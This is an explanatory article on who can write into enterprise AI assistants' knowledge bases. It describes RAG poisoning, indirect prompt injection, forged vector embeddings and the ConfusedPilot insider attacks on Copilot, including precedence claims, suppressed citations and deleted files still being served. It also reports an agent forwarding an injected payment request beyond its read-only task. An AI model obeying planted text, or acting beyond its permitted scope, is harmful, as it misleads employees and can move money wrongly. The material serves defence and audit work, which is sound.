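# Who can write into an enterprise AI's knowledge base and why that matters

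## How documents and messages reach an AI assistant's answers

An enterprise AI assistant is a program that answers employees' questions using their company's documents, mailboxes, chat messages, support tickets and customer records. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and Teams, and ChatGPT, once a company has connected its apps to it. Some assistants, called agents, also send messages, update records or submit payments.

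The language model inside such an assistant has general training that doesn't cover the company's travel policy or last week's price list. When someone asks a question, software finds passages in the company's documents that seem relevant and passes them to the model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Its main convenience, as Zhurekbay, Liu and Li note in *DenialRAG* (2026), is that a company can update the documents without retraining the model. Anyone else who can get text into the documents can therefore change the answers too.

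An assistant's knowledge base, or corpus, is everything it can retrieve from, including mailboxes and tickets as well as the official document library. A writer is any person or program whose text can end up there, whether or not anyone meant to allow it. Security specialists disagree about how to handle writers. Some think ordinary file permissions and trust in staff are enough. Others would control writing before it reaches the assistant, require a verified origin for every passage, screen incoming text, or limit the effects retrieved text can have. Each of these proposals applies at some point on the path from a document to an answer.

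### From a file to an answer

When an employee asks an AI assistant how long she has to file an expense claim, the assistant can use content fetched by connectors, software that links it to the company's systems. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* lists over a hundred ready-made connectors, for sources such as Google Drive, Salesforce and Zendesk. Synced connectors copy content into Microsoft's own store before she asks, and check periodically for changes. Each copied item consists of the text, descriptive data such as its title, and a list of who may open it. Federated connectors query the source live and leave the data where it is, according to Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview*.

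Where there is a copy, the software cuts each document into chunks, short passages that it can retrieve separately. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for developers, gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or part of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbouring chunks. Most sentences therefore appear in two chunks, and a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk usually appears whole in the next.

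A second model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. OpenAI's guide illustrates the benefit with a question about when people went to the moon. A sentence giving the date of the first lunar landing scores 65% for similarity of meaning despite sharing no words with the question, while the sentence with the most words in common, about a delicious moon cake, scores 28%.

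The chunks and embeddings form the index, which the assistant searches instead of the original files. How soon a change appears in the index depends on the product. Microsoft says that Copilot adds new documents daily from SharePoint sites that two or more people can access, and that edits to documents already in the index take effect immediately. Editing an indexed file is therefore a faster way to change Copilot's answers than adding a new one.

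The software may first rewrite the employee's question. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the manual for a tool that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in August 2026, describes a typical sequence. The software rewords the question for searching, splits it if it is complicated, searches by keyword and by meaning at once, then reranks the results and passes up to 20 chunks to the model. The two kinds of search produce two rankings, which the software has to merge. Anthropic also describes combining keyword search with search by meaning and removing duplicates.

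The software now assembles the prompt, the single text that the model will read. It contains the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved chunks. Microsoft calls supplying this material "grounding". The model writes its answer from the prompt, and the assistant shows it with citations that link to the sources. Readers can use the citations to check where a statement came from, but a citation doesn't guarantee that the statement is correct. Microsoft warns that Copilot can give outdated answers from an earlier version of a file, and the citation on such an answer can still be accurate.

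One answer may draw on many sources. OpenAI's announcement *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* gives the example of a briefing for a client call that ChatGPT puts together from Slack messages, emails with the client, notes from the last call and recent support tickets, so the client wrote some of the source material.

### The ranking rule

The step that decides which text the model sees is a simple one. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG, give the standard form. Let *q* be the question, *D* the collection of chunks and *E* the model that produces embeddings. The software computes a score for every chunk *c*,

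score(*c*) = similarity(*E*(*q*), *E*(*c*)),

and keeps the *k* chunks with the highest scores. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers: multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lists' lengths. For the tiny embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) this comes to 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings are longer (256 numbers in the OpenAI tool just described), but the arithmetic is the same.

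Suppose *k* is 3 and the company's real deadline for expense claims is 60 days. Someone adds a short note to a shared folder that gives the deadline as 90 days. The scores below are invented.

| Chunk | Score | Rank before the note | Rank after the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared note: the deadline is 90 days | 0.83 | – | 1 |
| Help page on filling in the claim form | 0.78 | 1 | 2 |
| Managers' guide to approving claims | 0.74 | 2 | 3 |
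| Finance policy: the deadline is 60 days | 0.71 | 3 | 4 |
| Guide to booking travel | 0.52 | 4 | 5 |

Before the note was added, the model received the finance policy and could answer correctly. Afterwards it receives the note, the help page and the managers' guide, and the only deadline in them is wrong. The policy is still in the index, unchanged and with the same score, but whether it ranks in the top three depends on how the other texts score. The note's high score is plausible, since a short text on a single subject can easily be closer to a question about that subject than a long policy passage that covers several.

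A larger *k* would help here, up to a point. With *k* at 4, the system also retrieves the policy, but the model then has to choose between two deadlines. OpenAI's guide gives a default of 10 results and a maximum of 50, so a real system would often retrieve both texts. Requiring a minimum score would not help, because the note has the highest score on the list. Commercial systems use more than similarity to rank results. Microsoft ranks results by their match with the question, their freshness and the user's context, and it treats content from outside Microsoft 365 the same as content inside it. Freshness would, if anything, favour the note. It would take experiments to find out how many such texts an attacker would need in a knowledge base of realistic size.

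### Who may read and who wrote

The assistant also leaves out anything the user does not have permission to open. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* describes one way to do this in a search service that companies use to build their own assistants. The application sends the question with a token that identifies the user. The service looks up the user's groups and roles and builds a filter from them. It then returns only the indexed documents whose access control lists, which name the people and groups allowed to open them, match the filter. If the service cannot perform the check, it returns an error and no documents.

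Microsoft states that Copilot can only access data the signed-in user has permission to see, and OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* makes the same commitment for connected apps. Without this limit, a junior employee who asks about salaries could get an answer from a payroll file that she could not have opened herself.

But the check applies only to the reader. In the expense example, the employee is entitled to open the shared folder, so the note passes just as the policy does. Copilot's index also covers the user's mailbox, and users may open everything in their own mailboxes. A message that a stranger sent this morning therefore passes too, even though the stranger has no permission to read anything in the company.

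A company can record who wrote each document. One of Microsoft's sample queries for Azure AI Search requests a document's author along with its file name, and OpenAI lets developers attach up to 16 attributes to a file and restrict a search by them. A company could therefore set a separate rule about writers, but somebody would have to fill in the attribute reliably and decide whose text to trust.

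*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts access control in one layer of defence and the integrity and provenance of the knowledge base in another. Provenance is the record of where a passage came from, who wrote, changed and approved it, and when. Of the 64 papers on attacks in the survey's selection, 42 deal mainly with text planted before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 papers on defences work mainly at that stage. Many of the other defences also target planted text, but only once it is in the index. These counts show what researchers have focused on and are weak evidence of how often companies are attacked.

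### False content and hidden instructions

Planted text can cause harm by making a false claim that the model repeats as fact, or by containing an instruction that the model carries out. Poisoning means deliberately placing either kind of text in a knowledge base so that the assistant gives a wrong answer or behaves as the writer wants.

An example of the first kind is a wiki page that gives a product's warranty as five years when it is really two. A support agent asks the assistant about the warranty, the assistant retrieves the page, and the agent tells a customer "five years". No component has malfunctioned, since RAG is meant to make models rely on retrieved text. Zhurekbay and colleagues observe that models often follow a retrieved passage over what they learned in training if the passage is coherent and sounds authoritative. They add that stronger or more recent models may resist better,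 because they compare the passage with what they already learned. That helps much less with one company's warranty terms than with public knowledge, because the training data probably contained nothing to compare the terms with.

The second kind is called indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides an instruction in their CV to approve the application, and the model follows it as if it came from the recruiter.

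David C explains that a model can follow instructions hidden in a CV because it receives one continuous text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. He contrasts this with SQL, the language of database queries. Attackers once slipped SQL commands into web forms in much the same way, and programmers fixed the problem by passing user input separately, so that the database can never execute it. Language models have no equivalent fix. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the retrieved text as data or training a model to give its proper instructions priority, but he thinks it very possible that no one will ever eliminate them.

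The difference matters for detecting planted text. A filter that searches for commands will find none on the warranty page, which looks like every other page on the wiki and may be somebody's honest mistake. False content can also cause harmful actions as well as wrong answers. If an agent that pays invoices reads a false bank account number for a supplier, it sends the money to the wrong account, even though the page contains no hidden instruction.

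### The confused deputy

Hidden instructions are dangerous chiefly because the assistant can do things that their writer cannot. Computer security calls this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost.

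Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the system, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a trusted program that is tricked into using its own powers for someone who lacks them.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents respect authorization, starts from the fact that an enterprise agent typically has far broader access than any one person who makes requests of it. In one of its examples, an accounts-payable agent opens a confidential record, then discovers that the payee has failed verification and refuses the payment. The refusal is correct, but the agent has already read a record that it should not have read for that request.

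Limiting an assistant to the asking user's permissions does not solve the problem, because the assistant still has far more access than a stranger who emails her. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how this can go wrong. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the restriction that the task was read-only. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment system accepts the order. The payment system can verify which program is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

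The damage a confused deputy can do depends on its powers. For example, Copilot's chat cannot write to outside systems unless the company adds that ability. David C goes further than Hardy, arguing that an ordinary confused deputy can be repaired but that language models are "inherently confusable".

### Attack success rate

Researchers who test these attacks mostly report one figure, the attack success rate. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an early study of planted text, defines it as the share of target questions to which the system gives the attacker's intended answer. If an attacker picks 50 questions and gets the intended answer to 20 of them, the rate is 40%. For hidden instructions, researchers count intended behaviours instead of answers.

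The attack success rate covers only the questions that the attacker chose, so a system with a high rate may still answer all other questions correctly. Studies of planted text also usually start with the text already in the knowledge base. A rate of 90% therefore does not mean that nine out of ten attempts on a real company would succeed, because some writers would never get their text in.

Comparing rates across studies is riskier still. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and each study measures that quantity properly. Their examples come from jailbreaking, where users try to talk a model out of its safety rules, but the argument applies here too. The first condition can easily fail because studies may allow different numbers of attempts. An attack that works one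 time in ten has a rate of 10% if each question gets a single attempt. If each question gets ten independent attempts and any success counts, the same attack on the same system has a rate of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The second condition depends on how the researchers define success. Zhurekbay and colleagues count a response as a success whenever it contains the exact text of the attacker's answer. This method is quick and consistent, but it also counts responses that mention the false answer only to reject it.

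## Who can write into what the assistant reads

A company that runs an assistant chooses the search software, the model and the model's instructions, but it writes only part of what the assistant retrieves. In their model of an attack, Zhurekbay and colleagues allow the retrieved text to come from editors, indexing programs, third-party documents or contributors inside the company, and they assume by default that nobody screens it.

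A company can work out who is able to write into its knowledge base by listing the channels that bring text in. For each channel, it needs to know how the system identifies the writer, whether anyone reads the text before it is indexed, and which users' answers can draw on it. The table shows typical arrangements, but individual companies will differ.

| Writer | Channels | Identity check | Review before indexing | Whose answers the text can reach |
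|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees and contractors | Wiki edits, shared files, chat posts | Company login | None for most pages and files; an editor's approval in some official libraries | Everyone who may open the page, file or chat |
| Administrators and pipeline operators | Permission settings, connectors, indexing programs, direct writes to the index | Administrator login, or a key that a program holds | Usually none | Potentially everyone who uses the index |
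| Customers | Support tickets, web forms | Customer account, or an email address typed into the form | None; staff read the ticket later | Support staff and anyone else who can see tickets |
| Vendors and partners | Guest accounts, shared folders, supplier documents | Login or one-time code tied to an invited address | None in a shared folder; an employee who files a document may read it first | Everyone with access to the folder or library |
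| Unknown external senders | Email, calendar invitations | None that establishes who the person is | Spam and malware filters | The recipients |
| Public web authors | Pages that the assistant searches or a connector copies | None | None, unless the company picks the sites | Anyone whose question leads to the page |
| The assistant and other agents | Saved answers, meeting summaries, edited pages, updated records | The user's login or a program's account | Whatever checking the user does before saving | Everyone who may open the saved text |

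### The writers one by one

A company login identifies the account that saved a page, but most wikis publish the page immediately, whether or not it is accurate. Copilot can also draw on casual writing. Microsoft has let it use public posts in Viva Engage, its social network for companies, since May 2025, and private posts there since June 2026.

An employee who can edit only one page can still influence the answers an AI assistant gives a much more senior colleague. Gojsalić (2024), in *RAG Poisoning in enterprise knowledge sources*, imagines a company wiki with an administrator, Alice, who can open its locked pages, and an employee, Bob, who can open only one page. The assistant can use Bob's page when it answers Alice because she is allowed to read it. Gojsalić's firm sells tests for this problem, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Staff with the widest access are the most exposed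 because the assistant can draw on more people's text when it answers them.

Editors of an official library can also change existing documents. Customers and strangers can normally only add documents, which is how many of the attacks that Tran and colleagues survey work. In the earlier example of the expense deadline, the false note had to outrank the finance policy. An editor could change 60 days to 90 in the policy itself, and no passage with the right number would remain.

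Pipeline operators run the programs that copy, split and index documents. They may work for the company, a cloud provider or a contractor. Some can change the stored copy without changing the original. If the assistant then gives a wrong answer based on the altered copy, an employee who follows the citation will find the correct original.

Customers write into the ticket system, which is designed to accept text from strangers. The assistant may retrieve a ticket to help with somebody else's problem before a support agent reads it.

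Vendors and partners usually gain access by invitation. According to Microsoft's *External or guest sharing in OneDrive, SharePoint, and Lists*, if an employee shares a file with a named outsider who has no Microsoft account, the service emails that person a one-time passcode. The code proves that someone can read mail at that address, which may still be true long after the project has ended. Suppliers can also email documents to employees. When an employee saves a supplier's price list in the company's library, the file system records her as the person who added it, and the record may not show that it came from the supplier.

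A stranger needs only an employee's email address to send text to an inbox the assistant reads. Mail systems can check that a message came from the domain it names, but anyone can register a domain. Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* describes a flaw, since patched, in which text in an ordinary email took effect once the recipient asked Copilot for a summary.

An assistant can read web pages written by people who may not know that the company exists. This happens when it searches the internet alongside company files, or when someone copies public material into the index.

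The amount of text written by assistants, the last row of the table, is growing quickly. In mid-June 2026 Microsoft began rolling out a preview that lets users create and edit SharePoint pages and lists by describing what they want in ordinary language. According to Microsoft's *Copilot in SharePoint will start rolling out to all tenants* (2026), the preview appears automatically for users with a Copilot licence unless their company opts out. An assistant's text may include material from any of the other writers in the table but carry the name of the employee who saved it.

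### How write access grows unnoticed

At the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages US government buildings, an employee changed a Google Drive setting so that anyone in the agency could find and edit documents about the White House. The files stayed open for years, according to records described by Newsday. More than 11,000 people worked at the agency (Maxwell School, *Williams Talks to Washington Post About Improper Sharing of Sensitive Government Documents*, 2025), and contractors also had access to the documents (GSA Office of Inspector General, *Sensitive Information Exposed in GSA's Google Drive*). Public concern was about confidentiality, but if an assistant had read the same drive, the permission to edit would have mattered just as much, because any of these people could have changed its answers.

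Software often gives people broad access to files by default, without anyone making a mistake. Until June 2023, the default option for copying a link at the University of Tsukuba let anyone who knew the link edit the file, according to the university's *Changing Default Values for Sharing in SharePoint and OneDrive* (2023). The security vendor Cyera warns in *That File in Teams?* that one company-wide setting can open files in Teams to the entire organization.

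Defaults have since become stricter. Microsoft (2026) is introducing a system, due to reach all customers by the end of November 2026, that gives each file a single main link. The link is view-only by default and works only for people the owner has added. Existing links keep working, however, and a person with several routes to a file gets the access of the most permissive one. The University of Oregon also left existing links unchanged when it made view-only its default, according to its *View-only sharing is now default in OneDrive, SharePoint*.

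Links that work for a whole company also never expire unless someone sets a date, according to *SharePoint Online Clamps Down on Company-Wide Sharing Links* (2026), an article on Office 365 for IT Pros, an independent site for administrators. In March 2026 Microsoft began offering a policy that sets a maximum life of 7 to 730 days, but it applies only to new links. Stricter defaults therefore slow the growth of write access but leave existing access in place.

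View-only links also don't stop an employee from getting her own text into other people's answers, because she can write the file herself and her colleagues need only permission to read it. Whether their assistants can find the file depends on the link. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) tested this with a company-wide link to a document about a fictional camera. Copilot found nothing about the camera for a second user until that user had opened the link, after which it used the document in its answer.

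This safeguard seems useful, but it has gaps. Microsoft says the system activates the link automatically for up to 100 individual recipients if the sender shares it from SharePoint or OneDrive on the web, in an Outlook email or in a Teams chat. A link for specific people makes the file available to Copilot for everyone the sender names, including all members of a security group. An employee who shares a file this way with a group that contains the whole staff can therefore make it available to everyone's assistant before anyone has opened it.

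Groups also make it hard to tell from a permission list who has access. Suppose a folder's list shows three names and a group called HR. The HR group contains another group for the payroll contractor's team, and the contractor's manager keeps that group up to date. Each person the manager adds can then write in the folder, although nobody has changed the folder's settings. *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (Minasyan, 2025) lists common causes of excessive access, including Microsoft's ready-made group "Everyone except external users" and files whose permissions no longer match those of the site that contains them.

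Guests accumulate in a similar way, because the employee who invited them has little reason to remove them. The weakest control is the "anyone" link, which Microsoft says requires no login and gives access that the company cannot audit. If the link permits editing, people the company cannot identify can change the shared content.

Programs can have more write access than any guest. A connector or agent often runs under a service account, an account that belongs to a program, and everyone who uses the program acts with that account's permissions. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) examines a system in which AI agents answer programmers' questions from a database of about 42 million entries on a body of software and the dependencies between its parts. The agents' tools share one connection to the database, with no separate permissions for individual users, so any logged-in user of those tools can change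 the facts that everyone else's agent relies on. On cloud machines, a program may also pick up credentials that another program has stored there, so an outsider who gets onto the machine may gain access closer to an insider's.

Employees can create the same problem by building an agent that runs on their own credentials and sharing it with colleagues, who then act with its maker's permissions. In July, Microsoft (2026) listed a feature to block such sharing as still in development. Digital IT News' *Netwrix Data and Identity Report Reveals Gaps in AI Security Readiness* reports that 76% of organizations in a 2026 survey by Netwrix, a security vendor, did not fully govern or monitor program accounts.

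### Writing straight into the vector database

All of these routes involve a document or record that somebody could open and read. But a person or program with write credentials for the vector database, which stores the embeddings, can bypass the documents and their permissions.

*VectorSmuggle* (2026) surveys the major vector databases and finds that they all require a login, encrypt the data and log who queried what. None examines incoming embeddings for unusual patterns or checks where a stored embedding came from when returning it, so once a user has logged in, the database treats a forged entry like any other.

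An attacker with such access can do more than one who can only add documents. An ordinary planted document has to resemble the questions it targets. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) tested artificial embeddings that did not come from any real text. The researchers inserted a small number of them into a database of several hundred thousand, without knowing what users would ask, and they became the closest matches for most questions. A company can also import such entries itself by downloading a public dataset with precomputed embeddings, in which case anyone who tampered with the dataset has written into the company's database without needing a password.

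Digital signatures on the documents do not reveal this kind of change. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) altered the embeddings stored in the database and left the documents' text alone. A company might try to catch such changes by computing each embedding again and comparing it with the stored one. But databases often compress embeddings, so even an unaltered entry differs slightly from the new calculation. The check has to allow for small differences, and an attacker can keep changes within that limit. With a common 8-bit format, 2–15% of questions were open to manipulation this way, and with the heaviest compression nearly all were. Checking the compressed entries prevented almost all of this manipulation, but a company first has to realize that the embeddings need checking.

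### What auditors have measured

Microsoft says oversharing (giving people more access than they need) is one of the most common risks for companies that deploy Copilot. The best public data on it comes from inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US government bodies.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reviewed 18,353 IRS SharePoint sites for *SharePoint Online Access and Security Controls Need Improvement* (2026) and found that 47% had no recorded method of controlling access. Another 52% relied on audit logs that the IRS did not turn on until October 2024, so for nearly three years their administrators could not complete the required access reviews. The auditors also checked individual users at three sites. The IRS could not justify access for 415 of the 479 users (87%) and had no record of who had granted it or when. The auditors chose those three sites by judgement,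 so the 87% cannot be generalized to the rest of the agency. The IRS has since told site owners to review their logs monthly.

The Department of Veterans Affairs struggled with scale. In July 2024 it had more than 200,000 SharePoint sites and over 142,000 administrators, according to VA OIG's *Improper Sharing of Sensitive Information on Cloud-Based Collaborative Applications* (2025). One administrator could not monitor the roughly 800 pages at a single facility, and other departments could create pages without the administrators' knowledge. Most administrators interviewed were self-taught. TVA OIG's *SharePoint® Access Management* found that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, was not properly training site owners to manage access.

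These auditors were looking for leaks of confidential information. Their counts of people with access do not separate readers from editors, so the count for any one site is best treated as an upper limit on how many people can write there. The missing records are more directly relevant, because an agency that cannot explain why someone has access probably doesn't know whether that person should be able to edit.

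Figures for private companies come mainly from vendors. Varonis' *2025 State of Data Security Report* (2025) covers 1,000 organizations and finds, on average per organization, more than 25,000 sensitive folders open to all employees, 15,000 enabled accounts that their owners no longer use, often because they have left, and 176,000 inactive identities belonging to outsiders. Varonis sells software for cleaning up access, and a few very large organizations may account for much of these averages. Even a small fraction of these numbers would add many uncounted writers.

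It is much harder to learn which sources companies connect. Product pages list what can be connected. Microsoft says, for instance, that a browser extension for Copilot Search brings in tickets, files, documents and tasks from other companies' sites. Vendors do not seem to publish how many customers connect a ticket system and how many connect only a document library. Copilot's index already covers the user's mailbox, so companies don't need to connect it.

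### Counting the writers at an invented firm

At a hypothetical firm with 1,500 staff, the assistant reads a policy library that 8 employees edit and files that any employee can share company-wide. It also reads project folders open to 200 guests, tickets from a public form that accepts any email address, and one mailbox, the accounts department's shared address. The firm has not connected employees' personal mailboxes.

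| Source | Who can write | Total writers so far | Whose answers the text can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy library | 8 editors | 8 | All 1,500 staff |
| Company-wide files | 1,500 staff | 1,500 | Up to all 1,500 staff |
| Project folders | 200 guests, plus staff | 1,700 | 60 staff on the projects |
| Public ticket form | Anyone with an email address | Anyone with an email address | 40 support staff |
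| Accounts mailbox | Anyone with an email address | Anyone with an email address | 12 accounts staff |

The first two rows add up to 1,500 people who can write into what the assistant reads, since the eight editors are also members of staff. Guests bring the total to 1,700. A manager asked "who maintains our knowledge base?" will probably answer eight, counting only the editors.

The ticket form then removes any limit on who can write into what the assistant reads, and the accounts mailbox would do so by itself. Anyone who can write to at least one source counts as a writer, so the total can never be smaller than the number of people who can write to the most open source. Even if the firm closed the form, expelled the guests and forbade company-wide sharing, anyone with an email address could still write into what the assistant reads as long as the mailbox stayed connected.

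The mailbox may not be the firm's worst problem, even though the total makes it look that way. The last column shows that a stranger's email can affect the answers of 12 people, while an editor's change to the travel policy can affect those of 1,500. A warehouse worker without access to the projects, tickets or mailbox gets answers based only on text that colleagues saved, so at most 1,500 people can write directly into what his assistant reads.

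That protection lasts only as long as text stays where it arrived. If an accounts clerk copies a supplier's new payment details from an email into a company-wide spreadsheet, the assistant can use the supplier's text when answering any employee, and the file's history lists the clerk as the source. An assistant that saves its summaries can move text the same way without anyone copying it.

### Drawing the map for a real organization

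A small team can draw the same map for its own organization in six steps.

1. List the sources from the assistant's settings, since the official document library is only one of them. Include mailboxes, calendars, chat, tickets, web search and anything the assistant itself saves.
2. For each source, write down every way text gets in, whether a person types it or a program delivers it.
3. Replace groups and links with the people behind them. For SharePoint, Minasyan describes a report that counts each user once, however many groups the user belongs to. Since August 2026 another report from Microsoft has identified individual files open to "Everyone except external users". A third, which Cloudscout's *SharePoint* (2026) listed as in development, would show every site that a given group can reach. Check separately which of these people can edit.
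4. Ask the operators for every account and key that can write to a connector, an index or a vector database, and find a named person who answers for each.
5. Fill in the identity check, the review and the reach for every channel, as in the first table. Start with the channels that combine a weak identity check with a wide reach.
6. With the operators' agreement, test the map. Put a harmless note about a made-up product through each channel, including an email from an outside address, and ask the assistant about the product from accounts in different departments. Delete the notes afterwards, and repeat the test whenever someone adds a connector or changes a sharing default.

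## The view that existing permissions and trust in staff are enough

A company that finds 1,500 people can write into its AI assistant's knowledge base may decide to do nothing about it. Nearly all of them are staff who could edit the same files before the company installed the assistant. On this view, the company should keep its file permissions in order and its logs switched on, but otherwise treat the assistant as another way to read documents.

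### Why permissions might be enough

Much of the case for this view appears in Microsoft's security documentation. Microsoft points out that an attacker whose hidden instruction takes effect can reach only what the person asking could already open. Copilot also needs the user's approval for sensitive actions such as sending an email. Microsoft hired an outside firm, Casaba Security, to test nine versions of Copilot, and says it fixed what the firm found.

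The limit on reading seems to hold in other products too. In May 2026 Microsoft tested Copilot against ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise. Microsoft was making a sales case against the other three, but in the basic test none of the four products gave a user anything from a file the user had no permission to open. The only lapse came in a stricter set-up, where an administrator had limited a whole site to certain groups and Claude gave a user outside those groups a rough summary based on search metadata.

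Internal writers are also identifiable. Employees log in with a second factor on company-managed devices, and their contracts let the company dismiss them for sabotage. Copilot's logs add to the evidence. Microsoft stores each question and answer in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. It keeps audit records for up to 180 days on the standard plan or a year on the premium one, with an option to extend to ten years.

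A dishonest employee doesn't need an AI assistant to pass on false information. A clerk can change a supplier's bank details in a spreadsheet, and a saleswoman can email her director false figures. Companies already have controls for this, such as a second signature on large payments, which works whether or not the false number came through the AI. This may be the strongest argument for the view, since it doesn't depend on the AI behaving well.

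Sceptics can also point to the research on poisoning, which tends to assume the attacker already has access. *ToxicRAG* (2026) lets its attacker add one document to the corpus for each question under attack, and treats as out of scope whether a real company would allow this. Sceptics can argue that if the attacker had to break in first, the break-in is the problem and the company should spend its money on preventing it.

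*TriShieldRAG* (2026) argues that anyone who can edit a shared wiki page already has all the access the attack requires. The objection that poisoning presupposes a breach therefore fails for insiders, because the company gave them write access on purpose. A sceptic can still argue that insiders could do the same damage without AI. Whether that is true depends on what an assistant adds to what an ordinary employee can already do with write access.

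### A false report that failed

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of an attack by a malicious insider. The team came from the University of Texas at Austin and Symmetry Systems, a data security company whose chief executive is one of the researchers. They attacked Microsoft's commercial Copilot with its normal protections in place.

The scenario has three employees at an invented firm that sells fleece jackets. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes a report on the last quarter with revenue of $11.1 million, $14.1 million and $25.3 million in three regions, all up from the quarter before, and a plan to expand into a fourth. Bob, the executive sales director, relies on Copilot for information about such reports. Eve, a saleswoman who works under Alice, wants to damage the business. She writes a rival report with revenue of $1.1 million, $4.1 million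 and $5.3 million, all falling, and a plan to shut down sales in the area. She shares it with Alice and Bob, as any employee could.

This attack failed. When Bob asked about jacket sales, Copilot described both reports, named their authors and linked to the files. Bob would have seen that the reports contradicted each other and probably asked Eve where her numbers came from. RoyChowdhury and colleagues conclude that a document containing false information is not enough by itself for such an attack to succeed.

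That is good evidence for relying on permissions and trust. Copilot found the genuine report, and the authors' names gave Bob a reason to prefer one report over the other. But this defence only works if a genuine document exists and the assistant retrieves it. In the earlier example of the expense deadline, the assistant didn't retrieve the genuine policy.

In another test of Copilot from August 2024, false content was enough to mislead it. Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning* describes an employee, Jane, who wants to mislead a colleague, Kris, about who will be the next head of Microsoft. She writes a single Word file about that question and shares it with him. Kris hasn't opened the file or seen the notification when he asks Copilot, which gives him the false name. Zenity mentions no genuine document that contradicted Jane's, which may well be why her file succeeded where Eve's first report failed.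 *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI agents that do security work, deliberately exploits this lack of contradicting evidence. Its false write-ups typically centre on claims that an agent cannot check against the source code or its task description.

### The five attacks

On her second attempt, Eve wrote in her report that it took precedence over all other documents, and Copilot then gave Bob only her figures. This worked whether she put the sentence at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Copilot still linked to her file, so Bob could have discovered who wrote it, but he no longer had a second report to make him suspicious.

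Claims of precedence are normal in company documents. A new travel policy usually states that it replaces the old one, and an assistant that ignored such statements would give worse answers. But file permissions record only who may write a document, not whose document should prevail. Eve was allowed to create and share her file. A human reader would have known from her job that she had no authority over the sales figures, but Copilot treated her file's claim of precedence as valid.

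The researchers went on to four more attacks. The times in the table come from their measurements.

| Attack | What the insider does | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Precedence | Claims that her report overrides the others | Bob gets only the false figures, with a link to her file | Answers change after 74–406 seconds |
| 2. Suppressed citation | Also asks, on grounds of privacy, that nobody cite the report | Bob gets the false figures with no link | 213–687 seconds |
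| 3. Blocked answer | Labels the report confidential | Copilot refuses to discuss the subject at all | 284–712 seconds |
| 4. Deleted report | Deletes the report, or the false text in it, once Copilot has indexed it | Bob still gets the false figures, with a dead link | Lasts 39–74 seconds after deletion |
| 5. Deleted confidential file | Asks about a file that its owner shared by mistake and then deleted | The insider gets the confidential content | Lasts 143–183 seconds after deletion |

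The second attack removes the link, the main safeguard that the first one left in place. Bob can then only trust the answer or discard it, and the researchers worry that he may take it for Copilot's own general knowledge. The third attack does harm without false figures. Bob was entitled to read Alice's report, but Eve's label on a different file on the same subject triggered Copilot's safeguards and cut him off from both files.

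For the timings, the team filled a SharePoint drive with text from HotpotQA, a public collection of questions and source passages for testing question answering. The drive had room for 500 folders of 1,000 files each. They added between 100 and 500 genuine documents related to the subject under attack, and planted malicious documents equal to 1% or 10% of that number. The tests therefore ranged from one malicious document among 100 genuine ones to 50 among 500. They then asked Copilot the same question repeatedly until the answer changed.

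One planted document changed the answer in 74 seconds. Planting more didn't speed up the attack. With 500 genuine documents, the first attack took 336 seconds with 5 planted documents and 406 seconds with 50. The percentages compare planted documents only with genuine ones on the same subject. One document is far less than 1% of everything a company stores.

All these times are much shorter than a day, which is how often Microsoft says Copilot adds new shared files to its index. RoyChowdhury and colleagues don't explain the difference, but Copilot also searches by keyword and may pick up new files sooner that way.

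In one of their experiments, restricting Eve's read permissions did not stop the attack. They took away her access to half of the 500 genuine documents and repeated the first attack with five malicious ones. The delay rose by about four minutes, from 336 to 587 seconds.

The paper gives times but no success rates for the attacks, so a reader can't tell how often they failed. Some of the printed answers combine Alice's revenue figures with Eve's falling percentages, which suggests that the answers are illustrations or contain errors. The experiments are still good evidence that an ordinary employee could do these things to Copilot in 2024.

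SPARK Lab's *ConfusedPilot*, a Q&A page by the Texas researchers, adds that they saw the same problem in systems built on other models. It attributes the problem mainly to companies setting up access control and data security badly, which is close to what a defender of permissions would say. But nobody had set permissions badly in the story of Alice, Bob and Eve, where a saleswoman shared a sales report with her manager and her director. The page also acknowledges that access rights are very hard to set up perfectly.

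### Stale copies of deleted documents

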